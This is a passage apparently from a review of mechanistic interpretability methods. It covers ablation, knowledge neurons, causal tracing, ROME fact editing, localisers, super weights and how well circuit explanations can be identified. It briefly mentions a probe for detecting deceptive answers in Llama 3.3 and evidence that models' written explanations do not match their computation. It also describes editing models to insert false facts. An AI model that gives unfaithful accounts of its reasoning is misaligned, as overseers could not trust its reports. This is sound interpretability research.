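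Garg and Beck also tested how well a linear approximation predicted the damage's effect on the output. In both small and larger language models, its errors were several times larger when the model failed to recover than when it succeeded. This resembles the dose results, where responses were nearly linear within the normal range but not outside it. But they describe recovery from damaged text as a separate problem from self-repair, and they did not identify components that compensate for the damage.

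### What an ablation with no effect can show

If removing a head has no effect on the tested prompts, the model can do without that head's normal output on those prompts, as long as everything else stays in place. This is useful to someone who wants to make the model smaller or hopes to remove a behaviour by deleting the head, but it does not show that the head was doing nothing.

McGrath and colleagues describe two toy circuits in which removing the first component doesn't change the answer, but for different reasons. In one, a later component always cancels the first one's output, so the first never affects the answer. In the other, the first component produces the answer, and the later one supplies it only when the first is missing.

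Further tests can distinguish these cases. Holding all later components and the normalisation at their original values isolates the head's direct effect. In the example at the start of this section, removing head A would then lower the score by 3.0 instead of 0.4. If the head acts through later components, path patching can test those connections one by one. Researchers can also remove likely backups before repeating the ablation, or vary the strength of the head's signal. If the head has no effect in any of these tests, it is much more likely to be irrelevant on the prompts used, although an unknown backup could still be compensating for its removal.

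Most single ablations are still informative because repair is usually incomplete. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so they usually stand out even when ablation substantially underestimates their importance. Components of moderate importance are the most likely to be misclassified, especially when some have effective backups and others have none.

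## Can removing single units show where a model stores what it knows?

A model that completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin" must link the two names somewhere in its parameters. Many researchers have looked for that link in the units of the feed-forward layers. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works*, describe units as the basic places where models store knowledge, but add that one unit often responds to several unrelated terms. If removing a few units erased one fact and left all others intact, those units would be good candidates for where the model stores that fact.

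### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for such units in BERT, which has 12 blocks with 3,072 units each. They hid the word "Dublin" in a sentence about Ireland's capital and recorded the probability that BERT gave to it. They then gave each unit a score:

$$\text{score} = \bar a \int_0^1 P'(\gamma\,\bar a)\, d\gamma$$

Here $\bar a$ is the unit's normal activation, P(a) is the probability of "Dublin" when the unit has activation a, and P′ is its rate of change. If only this unit varies, the integral equals P($\bar a$) − P(0), which is how far the probability falls when the unit is set to zero. A high score therefore means that removing the unit lowers the probability of the right answer.

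Such a unit might respond to the wording instead of the fact. Dai and colleagues therefore expressed each fact in about nine ways and kept only the units that scored high on most of the wordings. This left 4.13 units per fact on average. They adjusted the cut-off until the average was between two and five, so the low number is not a discovery about BERT.

Setting these units to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing the most active units instead lowered the probability by only 1.5%, so a unit's activity is a poor guide to its influence.

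The selected units also responded to sentences from the web that were not used to find them. Their activation averaged 0.485 when a sentence named both Ireland and Dublin and the hidden word was "Dublin", but 0.019 when it named only Ireland and the hidden word was random. Because the hidden word also changed, a unit that promotes any city name could show the same difference. Individual sentences are more suggestive. Ireland's units had an activation of 5.77 on a sentence calling Dublin the country's capital and largest city, but 1.27 on one calling it an iconic destination.

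### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts in whole layers with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the prompt with random noise. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. After "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the vectors of the tokens in "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then repeat the noisy run but restore the original activation at one token and one layer. If this raised the probability to 0.4, it would recover 43% of the drop. Repeating the restoration for every token and layer gives a map of where it raises the probability.

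Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model add what it has memorised about the subject, and that attention later copies this to the final token. Zhang and Nanda's comparison of noise with word replacement in the same model suggests that noise may have exaggerated the role of those feed-forward layers.

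Meng and colleagues tested their account by rewriting facts with a method called ROME. They treated the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, W, as a lookup table. The pattern of unit activations for "Space Needle" is the key, k, and the layer's output, Wk, is the stored value. To replace this value with a new one, v, that leads to "Paris", they changed the matrix to

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

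Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. The matrix C records which activation patterns are common in ordinary text, and including it keeps the changes to other stored values small. On a set of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the requested answer 99.8% of the time after the edit, compared with 22.2% before. The key k is a pattern across all of a layer's units, so the method does not assume that a fact is stored in only a few of them.

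### Does the trace show where to edit?

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best there. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

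These percentages overstate the case, because ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

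They suggest that an edit can override a fact from a layer that does not store it, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. A successful edit would then show where someone can insert a new answer, but not where the model stored the old one. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. That would explain why edits work in so many places, but it would also mean that a successful edit cannot confirm where a fact is stored.

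Hase and colleagues still consider tracing useful for finding where information about a fact is present during a run. They also conclude more broadly that understanding a model's mechanisms better may not always help people change its behaviour. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, accept the criticism of tracing but reject this broader conclusion. In their view, the editing methods failed to use the tracing results because they changed only feed-forward layers and left attention unchanged.

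### Facts or word patterns?

Niu and colleagues also doubted that the located units store facts. They applied Dai and colleagues' method to the grammar rule that "this" and "that" go with singular nouns and "these" and "those" with plural ones. In BERT, the method found one unit for singular and another for plural. The plural unit appeared in every pairing of "these" or "those" with a noun. By their measures, grammatical number was about as localised as facts such as Ireland's capital.

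Setting the plural unit to zero made words such as "both" and "several" less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, though that word can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more often appears with plurals. The unit therefore seems to reflect which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule.

Suppressing the units seldom changed the model's choice between a right and a wrong word, with at most 5.2% of choices becoming wrong. This is compatible with the 29% fall in the right answer's probability that Dai and colleagues measured, because an answer whose probability falls from 0.80 to 0.57, for example, is still the most likely one. Niu and colleagues cite success rates between 1.7% and 47.9% when others used knowledge neurons to edit facts in models.

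ROME almost always changed the targeted answer, but the change did not spread the way a change of belief should. After one edit, GPT-2 XL's answer for a person with a toothache was to see a lawyer, but its answer for a person with "tooth pain" was still to see a dentist. After another edit, the model gave Rome as the capital of Canada but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". The second example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the edit did not imply that Rome was no longer Italy's capital. Niu and colleagues also cite a test in which edits carried over to simple rewordings about 90% of the time, but to facts that follow from the new one only about 50%. For instance, if an edit changes where someone studied to Harvard, the model should also give the city as Boston, not Dublin.

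They conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge. Their results support this for the edits they tested. But a model might store "toothache" and "tooth pain" separately, so changing one would leave the other intact even if both were knowledge.

Later work has made the tests stricter without settling the dispute. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons*, for example, a 2025 study of models that process images and text, measures both how well suppressing the chosen units removes the target fact and how well the model retains other facts. An earlier method preserved other facts best but suppressed the target fact less.

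### Selective damage

Neuroscientists learn about the brain partly from damage that affects one ability and spares others. For example, people with injuries confined to the brain's language areas can have severe trouble with language but still do arithmetic. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) looked for a similar specialisation in language models.

They borrowed a method from brain imaging called a localiser, which compares responses to sentences with responses to lists of non-words. They gave each model 240 examples of both kinds and selected the activations that were most reliably higher for sentences. (What they call units are entries of the residual stream after each block, not feed-forward neurons. A model with 32 blocks and 4,096 entries has 131,072 of them.)

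They then removed the top 1% of entries and gave the models the prompt "The quick brown fox". Mistral 7B repeated the word "fool", but when they removed the same number of random entries instead, it continued correctly with "jumps over the lazy dog". Across ten models, removing 0.125% of the entries clearly lowered scores on language tests, while removing random ones had little effect.

The selected entries are therefore important for language, but the comparison does not show that they are important *only* for language. A model that repeats one word may be broken in a more general way. When AlKhamissi and colleagues used similar localisers for other abilities, they found entries specialised for reasoning in only three of the models, and entries specialised for understanding other people's thoughts in only four.

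A follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), tested 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters and reported more negative results. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the least active entries did significantly more harm than removing those the localiser had selected. Removing entries selected for mathematics also affected performance on stories about false beliefs more than removing entries selected for those stories. Like Dai and colleagues' comparison, these results suggest that high activity does not identify the parts a model depends on.

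In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) instead selected feed-forward units by their estimated influence on the answer. They used pairs of problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A unit's score is the difference between its activations on the two problems, multiplied by how sensitive the answer is to that unit. If the activations are 3 and 1 and the sensitivity is 0.2, the score is 0.4.

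They did this for 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they replaced the activations of the top 0.1% of units with their values on the altered problem, then tested the model on the other tasks. The table gives the average accuracy loss in percent.

| Units selected for | Other tasks of the same kind | Tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
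| Arithmetic, logic and code | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Shared vocabulary could explain some of this pattern, since problems about people use different words from problems about objects. But GPT-2, which can process these words but can't solve the reasoning tasks, showed only the division between language and everything else. This suggests that the finer divisions depend on a model's ability to solve the problems.

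The results contrast with those of Li and Subramani, who found that components selected for one task mattered almost as much for others. But they removed attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, and a layer can contain separate units for many kinds of task. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) gives a similar example from grammar, at a smaller scale. Ablating units linked to verbs in Llama 3 changed the part of speech in 46.3% of cases, compared with 4.5% for random units.

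Selective damage is good evidence that a model needs certain units for certain tasks, but it does not show what those units do. Units needed for arithmetic might store memorised sums, carry out one step of a calculation or pass on its result.

### When a few weights can break a model

Some individual parameters are so important that a model fails without them. Yu and colleagues called them super weights in 2025. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that setting them to zero in OLMo-7B raised perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss in nats, so the loss rose from 2.3 to 10.6 nats, almost as high as if the model had guessed evenly among 50,000 tokens.

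This result does not show that these weights stored the model's knowledge. The damaged model still answered 60.5% of a set of four-choice questions correctly, compared with 73.3% before and 25% for guessing, so it evidently kept much of what it knew even though it could hardly predict text. In the smaller OLMo-1B, accuracy fell nearly to chance. But in that model, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes in activation on all 1,000 texts that Subramanian and colleagues tried. Weights that do much the same thing for every text are unlikely to store what distinguishes Seattle from Dublin, though the model may need them to use that knowledge.

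Training such weights is also a poor way to add knowledge. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B, its accuracy on the questions fell from 60.7% to 26.3%. Training 4,096 random weights in the same kind of layer instead raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%.

Subramanian and colleagues found that removing the largest weights had no measurable effect in five other models. They chose those weights by size alone, though, so the models may have critical weights that this method missed.

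### What distributed storage predicts

A fact might not be stored in any single unit. Barez and colleagues trace the idea that networks spread concepts over many units to 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton and others. Suppose a model scores "Seattle" 4 points above "Paris" before softmax. The table shows what happens to this lead under three kinds of storage.

| What supplies the lead | Remove one unit | Remove half | Remove all |
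|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | 0 | n/a | 0 |
| Two units, each able to supply all of it | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 100 units with equal shares | 3.96 | 2 | 0 |

Removing one unit at a time would find the fact only in the first case. In the others, a researcher might wrongly conclude that none of the units matters. Removing growing numbers of units together can distinguish the last two cases, because a fact shared across units is lost gradually, while a fact with a backup survives until both copies are gone.

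Removing all 100 units may also damage other facts that use some of the same units. Subramanian and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that knowledge of a relation, such as the one between a country and its capital, was spread over many units. Different relations shared units, and switching off the units for one relation could affect another. Dai and colleagues had already found that two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared almost none.

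When units serve several purposes, it may be better to remove a direction that spans many of them, such as one found by a sparse autoencoder. But there may be no single correct way to divide a network into parts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to biology, where one can study organs, cells or molecules, and no level is the only real one. They recommend judging a division by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention. The best division for editing a fact may therefore differ from the best one for explaining how the model recalls it.

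Williams and colleagues also separate a representation's *vehicle*, the part of the network that carries information, from its *content*, what the information is about. Hase and colleagues' results cast doubt on where the fact is stored, which is a question about the vehicle. Niu and colleagues' results mainly concern the content, because even if two units do carry information about plural nouns, that information could be a rule of grammar or a record of which words appear together.

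### Could a model know something without storing it in one place?

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) proposes a sense of "knowing" that does not depend on finding a stored sentence. She takes it from the philosopher Martin Davies, who in 1990 described *tacit knowledge* as a middle ground between two other cases.

A traditional database has explicit knowledge. It answers a question about the capital of France by looking up an entry that lists Paris. At the other extreme, a system may only conform to a rule. A network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs fits the rule that cats have pointy ears, but it may fit the rule that cats have slit pupils equally well. Its correct answers do not show which rule, if either, describes what happens inside it.

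To know a rule tacitly, a system must have an internal structure that causes the behaviour the rule describes, even if nobody can read the rule off the system's parameters. Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge, which Budding calls semantic description, syntactic structure and causal systematicity. Causal systematicity means, roughly, that the same internal structure must cause the behaviour in all the cases the rule covers. Budding argues that transformers can meet these conditions, although Davies thought that neural networks could not.

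Budding's main evidence comes from Meng and colleagues' edits. After an edit that makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, the model may also mention the Brandenburg Gate when someone asks for directions to the tower. One internal change affects several related answers, as we would expect if those answers have a common cause. Budding calls the evidence convincing but preliminary. She acknowledges that some philosophers would not call this knowledge, because knowing that Paris is the capital of France normally requires a concept of France and of a capital.

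The toothache example shows how hard the third condition is to meet. If one structure produced all the model's predictions about dentists and sore teeth, changing it should also have affected "tooth pain". The result instead suggests that the model has tacit knowledge of something narrower, tied to the word "toothache". To show that a model tacitly knows the general fact, researchers would need to find a structure whose removal affects synonyms, rewordings and consequences together but leaves unrelated facts intact. That structure could be spread over thousands of units.

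## What is missing before these findings amount to an explanation?

Even if researchers found a structure whose removal affected exactly the answers it should, they would only have begun to explain the model's behaviour. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner say that a mechanistic explanation identifies the parts that produce a behaviour, how they affect each other, and how they are organised. Writing out the whole model as one formula would not count as a mechanistic explanation, even though the formula would give every output correctly.

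### Removing parts of a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether standard neuroscience methods lead to an explanation by applying them to a system that engineers already understand. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the Apple I's processor, that tracks the state of all 3,510 transistors. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start three video games.

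Disabling any one of 1,565 of the chip's transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others. These 385 belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that are not specific to any game, but a researcher could conclude from the results that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors.

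Recording the chip's activity was also misleading. Some transistors switched on at a rate that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, though they had no direct role in setting it. Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to a few signals, and some of these matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. The matches were real but did not reveal how the chip computes. An engineer would explain that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to an arithmetic unit, whose adders are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

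The comparison between the chip and language models works best for studies that remove one component at a time and measure a broad ability. A unit "needed for arithmetic" may be like a transistor "needed for Donkey Kong". It applies less well to the study of how GPT-2 chooses between two names. Jonas and Kording suggest that their results would have been more meaningful if the chip had repeated a single operation, but they had only the games. Researchers who study language models can write pairs of prompts that differ in one name and copy activations from one run to another.

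Language models are in some ways harder to study than the microprocessor Jonas and Kording analysed. Engineers designed the chip in modules, but nobody designed a language model's internal organisation, and its components often compensate when others are damaged. Jonas and Kording could also recognise a false conclusion because they knew what each transistor did, while researchers studying an attention head have no design specification to check their conclusions against.

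Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe the missing step as moving from causal relevance to causal role. They recommend stating what operation a component performs, then predicting which later quantities should change after an intervention and which should not. Researchers must also work out how the roles depend on each other, which may take several interventions. For example, when researchers briefly silenced one half of the brain in mice preparing to move, its activity recovered quickly, but this did not happen when they silenced both halves. This suggested that either half could maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which researchers could not have learned by silencing only one half.

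### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Without a blueprint, researchers need tests that rule out wrong explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether the usual tests rule out all but one explanation. They used networks small enough to check almost exhaustively, trained on simple logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

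| a | b | a or b | a and b | only a | only b | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One algorithm computes "a or b" and "a and b", and answers 1 if the first is true and the second false. Another computes "only a" and "only b", and answers 1 if either is true. They always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ, so an intervention should be able to distinguish them.

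Suppose some activation seems to hold "a and b". A researcher runs the network on the inputs 1 and 1, but replaces this activation with the value it has when the inputs are 1 and 0. If the network follows the first algorithm, its answer should change from 0 to 1. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

In a network with two hidden layers of three units, Méloux and colleagues found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, there were about 536 ways to interpret the units of each circuit as logic gates, or 45,543 interpretations in total. They also searched the network for places where it might implement each of two candidate algorithms. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

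The numbers are high partly because the test is easy. Apart from some added noise, XOR has only four inputs, so a circuit has few chances to fail. Two circuits also count as separate explanations even if they differ by only one harmless connection. Stricter tests, such as removing parts of both the circuit and the network and comparing the results, would probably eliminate some of these explanations.

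However, the problem grew with the size of the network. Increasing the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions. Language models are much larger than these networks and perform many more tasks, so it is unclear whether they allow more explanations or fewer.

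Several explanations may be acceptable if they serve the same purpose. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. However, someone who wants to remove a behaviour from a model needs to know whether a second mechanism can produce it.

### When the mapping does the work

The search for an algorithm inside a network also depends on how researchers translate activations into the algorithm's variables. They usually apply a function φ to the activation vector, swap one part of the result, and translate it back:

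$$h' = \varphi^{-1}(u_A,\, z_B), \qquad \varphi(h_A) = (u_A, z_A), \quad \varphi(h_B) = (u_B, z_B)$$

Here $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations on prompts A and B, u is the part that should hold the algorithm's variable, and z is everything else. The network then continues processing prompt B from h′. If φ is a rotation, u is the activation's position along one or more directions, as in the edits described earlier. But φ can also be a large neural network.

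Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any reversible function, researchers can match almost any algorithm to any network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for every possible answer some activation produces it. Each activation then identifies its input, so φ can assign whatever value the algorithm needs to u and map every swapped combination back to an activation that gives the predicted answer. This resembles the earlier argument that a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the model.

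Sutter and colleagues then trained such functions on the task of choosing between two names. When the functions were flexible enough, interchange accuracy was close to perfect even for untrained Pythia models with random parameters. Linear functions came close only for fully trained models, and their accuracy rose along with the model's own. But their accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's, so they too may have learned part of the task.

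*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) supports restricting φ to linear functions. It reports that no pretrained large language model is known to represent a variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks do. Sutter and colleagues interpret the evidence differently, citing work they believe shows that some concepts are represented non-linearly. If they are right, a linear search will miss those concepts.

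Even a linear function can produce a false match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one unit to a model of English that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman. The rest of the model doesn't use this unit, so the model behaves as before. But a direction halfway between this unit and the one that controls whether verbs are singular or plural links the two. Copying the value along that direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man can change the verb's number, as if English verbs depended on gender. The researchers found such false matches in real models, in tests of grammar and two-digit addition.

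One precaution is to test φ on examples unlike those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues trained their flexible functions on one set of names and tested them on another, interchange accuracy was low. Another precaution is to run the same analysis on a network with random parameters, because a language model's result can be well above chance and still be no better than the random network's. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which a brain scanner seemed to detect emotional responses in a dead salmon, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for testing many locations at once.

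*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons an explanation may fit: the data may be too weak to rule it out, or the network may have several mechanisms, each sufficient for the behaviour. Simpler probes and mappings help with the first problem, but the second requires more varied interventions, such as removing one mechanism before testing for another.

### Whose concepts are they?

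A test can also succeed with concepts that do not suit the model. Researchers first described Othello-GPT's board in terms of black and white, but "mine" and "yours" fit much better. For most of what a language model does, nobody has a list of likely concepts to try.

Sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to choose concepts in advance, but their settings still affect the results. With a larger set of directions, one direction often splits into several more specific ones. Many researchers see this as a sign that they have not yet found the true components. Williams and colleagues point to the phrase "carving neural networks at their joints" in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), but doubt that a network has only one set of joints. They think a coarse division and a fine one may both be correct, and that the choice should depend on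 what someone wants to explain.

Researchers must still determine what an activation represents. Millière and Buckner cite three conditions. The activation must carry information about a property, it must affect behaviour in a way that suits the task, and the model must be able to misrepresent the property. Probes test the first condition and interventions test the second. To test the third, a researcher could find sentences in which the model wrongly treats a singular subject as plural, and check whether the activation also encodes a plural. If it does, it is more likely to be the model's representation of number than a trace of the word itself.

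### Known mechanisms and shared tests

Jonas and Kording propose testing analysis methods on systems whose mechanisms are already known. Researchers have done this with tiny transformers built from known programs, where they can compare the circuit a method finds with the correct one. The transformer that learned modular addition is nearly such a system, because its algorithm is now largely known. A method that fails on these systems is unlikely to be reliable on larger ones. Success is less informative, because a built network may be much tidier than a trained one.

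Shared benchmarks would make it easier to compare methods on trained models. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts introduced CausalGym in 2024 to compare causal methods on linguistic tasks. It includes a control for memorisation like the one Hewitt and Liang designed for probes. But *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) finds no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is faithful, complete or useful. Barez and colleagues have since proposed a common framework with five dimensions, though they still list evaluation among the field's open problems.

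### What should count as an explanation?

Researchers struggle to agree on a measure partly because they want different things from an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a demanding standard. They require an explanation to be about the network itself, refer to real structures inside it, describe step by step how those structures cause the behaviour, and be falsifiable.

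Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. Both XOR algorithms are behaviourally faithful to any network that computes XOR, but they may not both be explanatorily faithful. A full copy of the network would be faithful in both senses without helping anyone understand it, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi also expect an explanation to compress what it describes into a form that people can follow.

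Such an explanation may not exist for every behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They argue that their approach cannot succeed if this conjecture is false. The trigonometric algorithm for modular addition supports it in one case, but the algorithms that models use for ordinary language may be far less compact.

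*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets a more practical standard. Researchers first declare which questions an explanation should answer, such as what would happen if they changed certain activations on arithmetic prompts. They then measure how often the explanation gives the right answer, and how uncertain that estimate is. Under this standard, an explanation can be good for one purpose and poor for another, and two explanations can both be good. However, success on the declared questions may be weak evidence of success on questions that nobody thought to include.

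Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, doubt that looking inside a model can explain its answers to the people who use them. They imagine a clinic that sends patients with chest pain to a heart specialist the same day if they score at least 2 points. Patients get 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for raised troponin (a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle) and 0.5 for being over 65, and lose 1 if there is a clear cause unrelated to the heart.

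In a clinic that scores patients with points, a 70-year-old with an abnormal heart trace has 1.5 points while the troponin result is pending and 2.5 if it comes back high, so a nurse can see exactly why the decision changed. The clinic later adds a chatbot. When a doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result were different, the chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture. Pafla and colleagues argue that a list of the chatbot's internal features would not solve this problem, because the staff need something they can check and change themselves. They add that the concepts in such a list often come from the researchers and not from the model.

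This is a good objection to presenting a circuit diagram to a patient or nurse as an explanation, but a weaker one to studying circuits. Pafla and colleagues accept that simplified accounts of a model's internals can help with analysis and debugging, and a developer can use a finding that would mean nothing to a patient or nurse. The clinic's score is also easy to understand because four facts are enough for the decision, which is seldom true of the tasks people give language models.

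### How far do the methods reach?

Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it. The most detailed explanations are of the smallest models.

| Result | Model |
|---|---|
| The algorithm for modular addition | A transformer with one block |
| A circuit of 26 heads for choosing between two names | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters |
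| A probe that detects deceptive answers | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters |
| Units that matter for one kind of task | Several models, up to 123 billion parameters |

The last two results come from much larger models, but neither describes a procedure the model follows. Sparse autoencoders also work at this scale, and Templeton and colleagues applied them to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The features these autoencoders find are candidate parts of a mechanism, but researchers must still work out how the parts connect.

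A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation is disposing the model to produce. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in 2026. It converts an activation a from a middle layer into probabilities for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{lens}(a) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\bar J\,a)$$

The model uses the matrix $W_U$ to turn its final residual stream into token scores. $\bar J$ estimates how a small change at a middle layer affects the final layer, averaged over many texts and positions. The Jacobian lens uses both matrices, while an older method, the logit lens, leaves out $\bar J$. Suppose a middle layer stores "left" in the first entry of the residual stream, later layers usually move it to the second, and $W_U$ uses only the second. The Jacobian lens would find "left", but the logit lens would miss it. Because $\bar J$ is an average, the Jacobian lens could still miss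 information that later layers move only in some contexts.

Dimofte and colleagues used this lens to choose where to probe the 20- and 35-billion-parameter models that crossed a small grid. They added up the probabilities the lens gave to direction words and called the logarithm of this total "loudness". Probes for the next move were more accurate at louder tokens even after the researchers excluded direction words and the two tokens on either side of each, so the probes were not just detecting words like "left" in the text. The same measure for words about the grid's layout did not predict how accurate the direction probes were.

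On its own, however, the lens predicted the model's choice poorly. When Dimofte and colleagues used the lens's top-rated direction as the prediction, it was correct 27% of the time in the smaller model and 33% in the larger, compared with 25% for guessing. Linear probes at the loudest tokens reached 80% and 50%, respectively. The lens therefore helped to find the information but could not decode it. The study did not test whether the models use that information.

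Barez and colleagues cover two other methods, Patchscopes and LatentQA, which describe activations in whole sentences. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a second prompt that asks the model to describe it, while LatentQA fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about activations. Both can express more than a probe with fixed labels, but a fluent description may be only a plausible guess. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites evidence that models' written explanations of their own answers often do not match the computation that produced those answers.

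Written descriptions of a model's activations need at least the same controls as probes. A researcher can check whether another model can write an equally good description from the prompt alone, without the activation, and whether the description changes when the activation comes from an unrelated text. If the description mentions a plan or a belief, changing the part of the activation that is supposed to represent it should change the model's behaviour in the way the description implies.

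### Predicting behaviour in advance

Researchers who understand a model's mechanism should be able to predict how it will behave on unfamiliar inputs before they test it. The closest examples so far don't achieve this in a large model. The circuit in GPT-2 small suggested how to make the model choose the wrong name, but that model is small. In modular addition, researchers could track a network's progress before its accuracy improved, but only because they already knew the frequencies the finished network used.

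Researchers have used activations to help forecast the effects of fine-tuning in larger models. For example, the distance between a model's average activations under different instructions partly predicted how widely a new behavior would spread. But this prediction rests on a correlation across many fine-tuned models and does not identify the steps by which the behavior spreads.

A fairer test could use the hundred BERT models that scored almost equally on familiar sentence pairs. Researchers would examine each model's internal mechanism without seeing its answers to the pairs with swapped subjects and objects. Before testing the models on those pairs, they would record which models they expected to follow the word-overlap shortcut, and on which sentences. To show that examining the mechanism helped, these predictions would have to be more accurate than predictions based on the models' behaviour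 on other sentences. The same test would be harder on a much larger model, because researchers would first have to find the mechanism.
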